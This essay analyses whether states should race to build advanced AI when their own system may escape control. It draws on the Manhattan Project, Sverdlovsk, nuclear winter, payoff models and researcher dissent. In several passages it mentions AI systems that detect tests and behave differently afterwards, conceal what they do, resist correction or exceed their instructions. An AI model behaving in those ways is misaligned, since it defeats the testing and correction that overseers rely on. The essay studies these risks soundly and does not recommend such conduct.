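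His complaint about secrecy seems right, and his remedy of having a second team work on the problem independently is sensible. Bravo is a weaker comparison. Its designers were making a best estimate of the yield, whereas LA-602 set the main unknown at its worst value and still found a huge margin at the temperatures a bomb could reach. But LA-602 did dismiss some reactions as too rare to matter, and Bravo went wrong because of a mistake of that kind.

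### What the people involved did

The possibility of ignition, which would have endangered everyone on Earth, caused some worry but no open dissent that affected the project. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton took it seriously enough to make it one of the main arguments for giving the bomb physicists "a separate place". Compton's argument made the possible danger a reason to expand the project.

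Shortly before the first test, a colleague at Los Alamos asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check the arithmetic behind the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct but could not vouch for the formulas, since nobody had done experiments at the necessary energies. He was pacing the corridor when a friend told him not to worry, because no one would ever blame him.

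Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe in March 1946 about a planned underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said the argument for running even the slightest risk of catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He worried most about a public backlash against science if people later learned how thin the evidence had been. The letter reached General Groves but apparently had little effect.

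Most of the physicists who understood the problem thought they had ruled out the danger that the test would destroy the world, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it beforehand. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2026 that the scientists ran the test believing they might destroy the world, when he warned that rivalry with China would lead AI developers to take excessive risks. His warning may be correct, but the history does not support it well. The physicists' silence shows only that they did not object to a danger they thought they had ruled out.

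### Biological weapons at Sverdlovsk

Biological weapons are a closer match to misaligned AI than bombs are in one respect, because a germ keeps acting after its makers lose control of it. A contagious germ can spread back to the country that made it. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, but the wind can carry its spores.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later plotted where the victims had been that week and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Sheep and cows had died in villages up to 50 kilometers away along the same line. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

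The accident did not stop the program, which already violated the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The authorities moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Ken Alibek, a military physician, took charge in the 1980s and developed a more potent version. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that when the scientist Nikolai Ustinov died in 1988 after accidentally infecting himself with Marburg virus, Ustinov's colleagues recovered the strain from his body, found that it was more virulent, and adopted it for a weapon.

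Several things may explain why the scientists carried on. Secrecy and the story about meat kept many from learning what had happened, and dissent in the Soviet military was dangerous. The disaster was also confined to part of one city and did not threaten the Soviet Union, so by the definition above it was at most a warning of own-side risk on a larger scale.

Alibek's own explanation was that he and his colleagues believed the United States had a secret program too. In December 1991 he toured American sites as part of an official delegation and concluded that it did not. He resigned within weeks and later defected to the United States. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed another of the program's institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989 and exposed the program from there, so someone could leave without first learning the truth about the rival. Still, danger at home had not made Alibek or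 Rotblat leave, and news about the rival did.

### Nuclear winter

Long after states had built their nuclear arsenals, scientists recognized that smoke from a nuclear war could also endanger the side that built the weapons. There had been earlier hints of harm to the atmosphere. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, estimated for Los Alamos how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air with radioactivity. But nobody in the early program seems to have given much thought to smoke.

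In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that the fires of a nuclear war could fill the air with enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. The following year a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that the smoke could bring freezing temperatures to the middle of continents, even in summer. Sagan argued that a large first strike might therefore be suicidal even if the other side never fired back. Other researchers soon predicted much milder cooling, and the severity remains in dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord considers human extinction a real possibility.

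By then states held more than 50,000 warheads. Researchers at Los Alamos and Livermore ran their own climate models while their colleagues went on designing weapons, and no known wave of resignations followed. Weapons scientists had a fairly good argument for staying. Nuclear winter would result from firing the weapons in large numbers, so it is a reason never to fight a nuclear war. Someone who believed that American warheads prevented such a war could accept everything Sagan said and keep working on them.

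A weapons program can therefore endanger its own country without its staff objecting. However, none of these cases involved both a danger to the whole country and a widespread belief among the staff that merely building the weapon might cause the harm. People who fear loss of control think a national AI project would involve both. The weapons cases cannot show how that project's researchers would respond, although Compton's remark suggests that such a belief could move even a manager.

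### No comparable calculation for AI

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every cognitive task, inherently puts each side at risk from its own project. If such a system could overpower a great power's armed forces, as supporters of the race believe, they argue that losing control of it would also threaten the survival of the state that built it. They add that it would give one state a decisive lead only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which in theory is when it would be hardest to control. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too.

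The first step of this argument is persuasive, but it covers only how bad a loss of control would be. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely it is. A government could accept that losing control would be that bad and still trust its engineers to prevent it, much as it trusts them with nuclear warheads.

A government has no accepted way to calculate whether that trust is justified. Physicists could assess whether a bomb would ignite the air by comparing the energy gained with the energy lost. But a trained AI system's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers whose combined effect researchers understand only in part, and they have no worst-case value, comparable to the size of a nitrogen nucleus, that limits what the system might do. Developers have to rely on tests, which show how a system behaves in the situations they thought to try. A system that can detect when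 it is being tested might behave differently afterwards.

Small-scale tests are also less useful for AI than for the bomb. A nitrogen nucleus obeys the same laws in an accelerator as in a fireball, but a weaker AI system may lack the abilities that would make a stronger one dangerous, such as concealing what it is doing. Its good behavior is therefore limited evidence of how its successor will behave.

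The risk also grows with the capabilities that make an AI system useful. Wiescher and Langanke note that larger bomb yields similarly reduced the estimated safety margin, but LA-602 calculated a minimum for that margin, and a country could keep building bigger bombs without going below it. A national AI project would be paying for a system that can plan over long periods, find weaknesses in software and work without supervision. A misaligned system would need those same abilities in order to resist correction. Methods of control might improve as fast as capabilities do, but nobody has shown that they must.

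### How researchers disagree

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about 100 experts helped write, found broad agreement that the AI systems of that time could not cause a loss of control. Some of the experts thought loss of control was implausible within the next several years, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it serious enough to deserve attention.

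*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes one of the more careful sceptical arguments. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the major AI risks. They think people can control a system without perfecting its aims, because they can also monitor it, limit its access and build in ways to shut it down. They add that organizations adopt new technology slowly and would want a system to prove reliable in minor tasks before giving it power over important ones.

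This account is reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but less reassuring for a state that fears losing a race, because such a state has a motive to skip the slow stage of earning trust. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, so their argument does not directly cover a national AI project with military aims. But their point about layers of control applies anywhere, and a state laboratory might well have stricter security than a company.

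Some people at the leading companies are much more worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that alignment researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Another researcher, Sam Marks, says nobody has a reliable way to align these systems. The 2026 newsletter *AI #185* summarizes a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that capabilities are advancing quickly while alignment falls behind and AI systems become harder to monitor.

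These people know the systems well, and their warnings could cost their employers business, so the warnings are hard to dismiss as marketing. But a figure such as 10 percent is a personal judgment, and a colleague with the same information could honestly say 0.1 percent. People who fear catastrophe may also be more likely to choose alignment research. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, make the most confident scepticism harder to defend, though none came close to endangering a country.

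Such disagreement may make it easier for a project to proceed. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a paper in the *European Journal of International Relations*, links the building of the bomb partly to disagreement about whether it threatened humanity's future. Leading scientists called for international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded. The same pattern may hold for AI.

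It also changes what an objector can achieve inside a project. Teller's colleagues could check his idea by calculation, and he soon accepted that he had been wrong. If a researcher told the director of a national AI project that its next system might escape control, no calculation could settle whether the researcher was right. The director could prefer the judgment of someone less worried, and might be right to do so.

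A researcher who has looked at the evidence and thinks loss of control very unlikely has no reason to give weight to this difference from the bomb. For her, R2 depends entirely on what the rival would do with a working system, as it did for the physicists of 1942 once they had ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

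## When own-side risk defeats the argument and when it does not

A researcher who fears loss of control still has to consider what would happen if her side held back. If the rival built a system that was just as hard to control, holding back would not have removed the danger. Both the danger and the rival's likely conduct therefore matter, and a short inequality shows how they combine.

### A condition for building

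Let *a* be the chance that our system escapes control, *b* the chance that the rival's system does, and *q* the chance that the rival builds if we abstain. Let *W* be the value of our building the system and keeping control of it, *N* the value of nobody building it, and *R* the value of the rival building it and keeping control. A catastrophe counts as 0, whoever causes it. Building is then worth (1 − a)W on average, and abstaining is worth (1 − q)N + q(1 − b)R. The rival argument holds when

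(1 − a)W > (1 − q)N + q(1 − b)R.

This model assumes that the first side to build decides the outcome, whatever its rival builds later, and that our side would be first if it tried.

Suppose that W = 1, N = 0.9 and R = 0.3. Our side does best if it has the technology, almost as well if neither side has it, and much worse if the rival gets it. With no own-side risk, building is worth 1 and abstaining is worth at most 0.9, so the argument holds at every q, even if our side knows that the rival will not build.

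If a and b are both 0.3, building is worth 0.7 and abstaining is worth 0.9 − 0.69q, so the argument holds only if q is above about 0.29. Own-side risk has made the argument depend on what the rival does. Rotblat's choice also depended on the rival, but for a different reason. He wanted a bomb only to deter a German one, so for him W was below N from the start. Own-side risk can put even someone who is enthusiastic about the technology in a similar position.

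With these values, own-side risk makes no difference until a passes 0.1, because until then building is still worth at least 0.9. Many researchers think the danger is at least that large. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace reported surveying more than 550 AI researchers the previous summer. Nearly half thought that high-level machine intelligence would have at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad impact, such as human extinction. But their answers covered every kind of disaster, so they might put the risk of losing control of one particular system lower.

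If the rival is certain to build (q = 1) and both systems are equally risky (a = b), the risks cancel out and the condition reduces to W > R, the old premise that it would be worse for the rival to have the technology than for us to have it. When the rival is certain to build, own-side risk can defeat the argument only if our system is much more dangerous than the rival's. In the example, a would have to exceed 0.79 with b at 0.3.

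A careless rival strengthens the case for building, which is the careful-developer argument. If b is 0.6 and a is still 0.3, the threshold for q falls from about 0.29 to about 0.26. The effect is small here because our side already puts a low value on the rival's success. Someone who cares mainly that humanity survives, and much less about which country wins, might set R at 0.8. For her, the rival's carelessness lowers the threshold from 0.59 to 0.34.

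| Case | a | b | R | Building is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No own-side risk | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 (it is better at every q) |
| Equal risk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Careless rival | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Equal risk, rival's success nearly as good as ours | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Careless rival, rival's success nearly as good as ours | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| Both careless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.64 |

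The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure most of these quantities. Changing one number can reverse the result. For instance, someone who expects advanced AI to cure many diseases might value a world without it at only 0.6, and then the argument holds at every q even if a is 0.3.

### How racing raises the risk

The inequality treats a as fixed, but a side that races may take more risks than one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so it can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. All teams have the same level of "enmity" toward each other, ranging from 0, where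 a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that differences in skill can matter as much as differences in precautions, and that no team knows its own skill or any other team's. The formulas then give a 50 percent chance of disaster with two teams at full enmity, and 80 percent with five. If the enmity between two teams is half as strong, both take every precaution and the risk disappears.

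More information usually increases the risk in this model. A leading team that knows a competitor is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and with two teams at full enmity the risk rises to two-thirds. This counts against the hope that openness will calm a race, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

Enmity corresponds to 1 − R in the inequality when W is 1, so the value of 0.3 for R means an enmity of 0.7. At that level, two teams run a risk of about 29 percent if they know nothing about each other's capabilities and about 54 percent if they know everything. Fear of the rival makes people want to build, and it also makes them build less carefully. A real project has more choices than a single level of safety, so these percentages are not forecasts, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

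Another, more practical reason to expect it is that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out. Much safety work also consists of tests for dangerous behavior, which are of little use to a project that cannot risk stopping when a test finds it.

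Supporters of racing reply that slower development would slow safety work too, because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them as assistants. They have a fair point about when the research can happen, but faster development does not give researchers more time with each generation of systems. A rich project could hire more safety researchers if it did not need the same people to increase capabilities.

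This matters most for the careful-developer argument, because our side's care is an advantage only if our side stays more careful than the rival while racing. If racing raises our own risk from 0.3 to 0.6, the same as the careless rival's, the threshold for q rises from 0.26 to 0.64.

In her Time essay, Grace objects to the comparison with an arms race. One side can win an ordinary arms race, she argues, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. She compares the situation instead to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because he fears Bob might, and thinks he can "sprint more carefully than Bob". The inequality counts only the first builder's risk, whereas on the ice every extra runner adds weight. If several projects can each lose control of a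 system, a careful newcomer may increase the total risk even though it is the safest of them.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theorists would describe the race as either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side races only if it expects the other to race. Without own-side risk, the example is like a prisoner's dilemma, because our side builds at every q. With a 30 percent risk on each side, the example is like a trust dilemma, because our side abstains if it trusts the rival to abstain and builds otherwise.

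Katzke and Futerman base their case for a trust dilemma on loss of control and two other dangers that would make each side prefer mutual restraint. First, a rival that expected to lose everything might attack before our project was finished. Second, even a fully controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race. That loss would lower W in the inequality.

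Their payoffs are 10 for each side if both cooperate and 1 for each if both defect. Their table appears to list the column player's payoff first in each cell. If so, a side that defects alone gets 2 and the side that cooperates gets 0, which is the trust dilemma the text describes. Under the usual convention, the row player's payoff comes first. The lone cooperator would then get 2, so cooperating would always be best and there would be no dilemma.

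Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational state might build a superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, the United States thinks that if it builds one, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese military dominance as no better than loss of control. A state that puts its own survival first will then build. In the terms used above, a is 0.1, q is 0.2 and R is 0. If W and N are both 1, building is worth 0.9 and abstaining 0.8.

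This result depends on treating defeat as being as bad as extinction. Suppose instead that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that its success would be worth 0.6 to the United States. Abstaining would then be worth 0.908, slightly more than building. Compton's remark about the Nazis implies that he put R well above 0. The original example is also a trust dilemma, since the United States would hold back if it thought China was less than 10 percent likely to build.

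Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, which they think captures the view of people who favor racing, and adjust the payoffs with each argument. They warn readers to pay attention only to the order of the numbers below, which are one side's payoffs.

| After counting | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
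| The view of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts that the winner could dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the third step. Strictly speaking that is true, but racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Only the last step turns the game into a trust dilemma, and that step assumes that cooperation would go well. Anyone who doubts that the two governments can cooperate could reject that step.

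Their argument could be stronger. In the second row, they count the catastrophic risks only when both sides race, but a side that races alone could also lose control. If that danger is large enough, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint even without any special benefits of cooperation.

They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think no state is in that situation, partly because racing gives a rival a reason to race too. In 2025 they also doubted that a race had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and anyone could download many of those systems. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI. American leaders have talked much more about a race since then, but that is weak evidence about what Beijing would do if the United States held back.

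### Whether anyone could verify restraint

A government might accept all this and still race because it could never be sure that the other side was holding back. How sure it would need to be depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is above about 11 percent. That threshold rises to a third with the final numbers in *Against racing to AGI*, and to about 71 percent in the example with a 30 percent risk on each side. So the claim that imperfect verification would be good enough is only as strong as the claim that a race would be disastrous.

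Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need huge data centers, which satellites can see. Inspectors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could provide more evidence. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman point out that in arms control generally, inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets, and a state may prefer an arms race to that exposure. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be manageable here because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy.

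That seems doubtful for the kind of project the United States is most likely to have. If the government works through companies, the same data centers may train systems for the state and serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. In either case, an inspector could count the chips but would have trouble establishing what they were doing.

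Insiders could help verify an agreement between rival governments, because they know what a project is training. A government that expected its own researchers to report a breach would find it harder to cheat, and its rival would have more reason to trust it. This would work only if researchers on both sides could speak out, and a Chinese researcher would probably face greater danger for doing so than an American one.

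Threats might replace some of the trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which each state would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They think this might gain time but are unsure whether it is wise. Better security could make covert sabotage impossible and leave missiles as the only threat, and a state might fire them at a data center by mistake. Sabotage also does little to stop methods and chips from steadily improving.

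### A rival that does not share the fear

The other serious reply is that the rival may not believe in the danger. The rival's choice depends on the risk it thinks it is running, not the actual risk. If Chinese leaders thought their own system would almost certainly stay under control, they might race whatever the United States did. That would put q close to 1, where equal risks cancel out and the rival argument holds in the example. If only one side feared losing control, even with good reason, neither side would hold back.

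The events of autumn 2026 give some evidence of what China's leaders think. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei wrote that pacing worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that Amodei wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers abroad.

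ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the CEO's essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

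This was a rejection of a package, so it is weak evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown on equal terms. Chip controls make sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival will race anyway and the best hope is to slow it down. In a trust dilemma they have a drawback, because they lower the rival's ability to build but also give it a reason to think that restraint is a trick. A supporter of Amodei's plan could answer that the controls give American companies the lead they need to slow down safely. Both effects may be real, and nobody knows which is larger.

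Beijing has shown some signs of concern about AI risks. The head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, although that phrase could mean many things besides loss of control. President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. That would have done little to reassure a Chinese researcher who wondered whether the Americans believed in the danger.

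Less than two weeks after that exchange, Trump and Xi Jinping's September summit produced plans for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It was unclear which incidents would count as serious. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent planned for the two sides to share methods of testing AI systems at their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, but expected them to go on competing.

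None of these plans limits what either country may build, so they do not lower q directly. Shared testing methods might lower both a and b and help each government see the danger the other sees. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that analysts likewise saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue. The autumn's events give a researcher in an American project equal reason to doubt anyone who is certain that China will race regardless or that it will stop.

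### Whether building keeps the technology from the rival

The argument so far assumes that whoever builds first decides the outcome. That assumption fails if the rival can steal what our side builds, as the Soviet Union did from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. He worked at Los Alamos while security officers compiled their worthless dossier on Rotblat. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

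Even with stolen bomb secrets, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium. A thief who copies an AI system's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the finished product and needs only enough chips and skilled people to run it. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, companies in 2025 could not prevent theft by a determined state. They cite a five-level security scale that put AI companies at level two or three, when only level five would stop the most capable states. Moving up would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. A national AI project could have better security than a company, but so could the Manhattan Project, and its secrecy did not protect it from insiders.

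A rival can also copy a system's abilities without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the system's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. ABC News reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a common practice. A secret project that sold no access to its system would largely avoid this problem, though its weights could still be stolen.

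Copying affects both sides of the inequality. Suppose the rival has an even chance of stealing our system, and a world in which both sides have it is worth 0.6. If we keep control, our success is then worth 0.8 on average instead of 1. With a 30 percent risk on each side, the threshold for q rises from 0.29 to 0.49. If the rival keeps up partly by copying, it would progress more slowly without our work to copy, so q may be lower than its recent progress suggests.

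Katzke and Futerman turn this into a dilemma. If espionage works, the rival keeps pace and our project gains no lasting lead. If it fails, the rival may see an attack as its only way to avoid defeat. The history of the bomb supports the first half well. The second is more speculative, since the Soviet Union did not attack American bomb plants during the four-year American monopoly, though it had little means to do so.

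Theft would be particularly dangerous if the system were misaligned. The thief would get its unintended aims along with its abilities, but might not get the monitoring tools or experienced staff that had kept it under control. The rival could then lose control of its copy even if our side kept control of the original.

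## Staff who come from commercial laboratories

Even if a country should not build an AI system it may lose control of, one researcher's refusal to help may change nothing, because someone else could take their place. This replacement argument may be weaker for AI than for the bomb because an AI project would draw staff from commercial laboratories. These researchers may risk less by refusing, objecting or leaving than Manhattan Project scientists did, and they may be harder to replace.

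An open background cannot fully explain the difference, because many of the physicists at Los Alamos had one too. They came from universities, where they had published freely and argued with anyone they liked, and they gave up both freedoms when they joined. They could also return to universities afterwards. Rotblat went back to Liverpool and later turned to medical physics, so his skills were no longer used for weapons work.

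AI researchers differ from those physicists in more specific ways, some of which make dissent easier and some harder. They can still speak publicly and can change employers without changing their line of work. Many hold valuable shares, and many work beside citizens of the country their government regards as its rival.

### Changing employers

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind over the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Someone with these skills who objects to an employer's conduct can find another job quickly, perhaps at higher pay.

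The same figures suggest why leaving achieves so little. Three in five of the people who left went to one of three direct competitors, all American. A researcher who quits one of these companies on principle and joins another does not weaken the national effort, because her labor stays within it. DeepMind was also still hiring about two people for every one it lost, down from about twelve in 2023.

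The replacement argument is weaker where it assumes that the substitute will be as good. Relatively few people have trained the most advanced models. In June 2026, John Jumper left Google for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer left it for OpenAI. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and Shazeer had co-led work on Google's Gemini models. If a few dozen people of that rank refused to work on any part of a project, they could probably slow it down.

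So far, though, moves between laboratories are weak evidence that staff act on conscience. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of competitors' offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the race and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public. A national AI project that merged the companies would end even this kind of exit, because staff would have no other domestic employer to go to.

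### Shares

No one at Los Alamos stood to make a fortune from the bomb. Many AI researchers own part of the company they might want to criticize, so they could lose money if their warnings frighten investors or bring on regulation.

OpenAI once made this incentive explicit by tying exit agreements to shares that departing staff had already earned. Fortune (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher there, gave up his shares to avoid being bound by the agreement. Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares but admitted that the provision should never have been in its documents. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

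Such sacrifices make a warning more believable, but few people will make them. Shares can also make it easier to speak out once their owner has secured them. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024, testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion. Someone with that much money does not need to worry about his next job. The pressure to stay silent is probably strongest on junior researchers whose shares have not vested or who cannot yet sell them.

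How much of this would still apply depends on how the project is organised. A state laboratory would pay only salaries, which would remove both the reward for silence and the financial cushion that lets some people resign. If the state worked through companies, large government orders would raise the value of their shares, and staff would have a personal stake in the project going ahead.

### Finding other doubters

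The Los Alamos scientists who were afraid to take a stand alone did not know why Rotblat had left. AI researchers can learn much more easily who agrees with them, even across rival companies. In July 2026, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, about 1,337 employees of leading laboratories signed a joint request for government help in pacing AI.

Signing a statement with a thousand others is easier than confronting an employer. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes trying to hold the company to its commitment against supporting "killer robots". The researcher spent several months asking people to act, including senior figures known for their concern about AI ethics and safety, and nearly all declined. They knew others shared the concern, so isolation cannot explain their refusal.

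Commercial laboratories are also less open than they were. According to Nolan, DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products. The company did this to protect itself from competitors, without a state order. AI staff may therefore have lost some of the openness that supposedly sets them apart before a national project begins.

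### Colleagues from the rival country

The argument "If we don't, they will" assumes that the speaker and the listener belong to the same "we", which is a poor assumption in an American AI laboratory. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Individual companies do not publish such figures.

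Many of these researchers come from China. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those at American institutions, 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. Of the 100 who had taken theirs in China, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 and ten had moved to Chinese ones. KrASIA, a technology news site, cites a later study in which 38 percent of top researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

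For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). So this difference from bomb projects applies to an American project but hardly at all to a Chinese one.

Los Alamos had many foreign-born scientists too, including Bethe and Teller. But many of the Europeans had fled Hitler, so they had even more reason than their American colleagues to fear a German bomb. A Chinese researcher in California may have parents in Shanghai and friends at Chinese laboratories, and may not think a Chinese lead would be a disaster. For that person, R2, the premise that the technology would be worse in the rival's hands, may be plainly false.

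Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024, resigned partly because the company talked about China in this way. Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, attributes about 40 percent of his decision to strong disagreement with what he calls Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description too. He could not explain the other 60 percent because it involved internal information. (KrASIA mentions another researcher of the same name, who moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent.)

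Yao left on 19 September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. He had rejected his employer's version of the rival argument but kept building advanced AI for an American company. His case shows that a researcher can easily leave over the national "we", and that the national effort may lose little when he does.

Foreign staff may have better reasons to object than their colleagues, but they also have more to lose. A worker on an employer-sponsored visa may have to leave the country if he quits. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, which Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Someone who already feels under suspicion might reasonably fear that officials would treat his dissent as disloyalty. Rotblat, a Pole, found that there was a dossier accusing him of being a spy.

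A government can also remove foreign staff from the work. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for all users worldwide and for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Just Security, officials had earlier floated a wider ban on foreign employees' access to the most advanced models but dropped it after companies objected. Such a ban would remove many of a project's best people and some of those least likely to accept its reasons for racing.

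### Project Maven and its sequel

The best-known success of organized dissent at an AI company came in 2018, when Google employees protested against the company's contract for part of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Several employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google in protest against a business decision. More than 4,000 people signed a petition telling the company to leave "the business of war". On 1 June Google said it would not renew the contract.

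The staff could win this dispute because Google could give up the contract without losing much. It was worth only $9 million, although internal emails showed that executives expected it to grow past $250 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

The Pentagon soon found another supplier, the data company Palantir, and by May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that American forces were using Palantir's Maven system in every regional command by March 2026. Anyone who said in 2018 that "someone else will do it" was right, but that doesn't make the protest pointless. Google went on to pledge that it would not develop AI for weapons,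 and it kept that pledge on its website until February 2025. It is unclear whether the change of supplier delayed the military's system.

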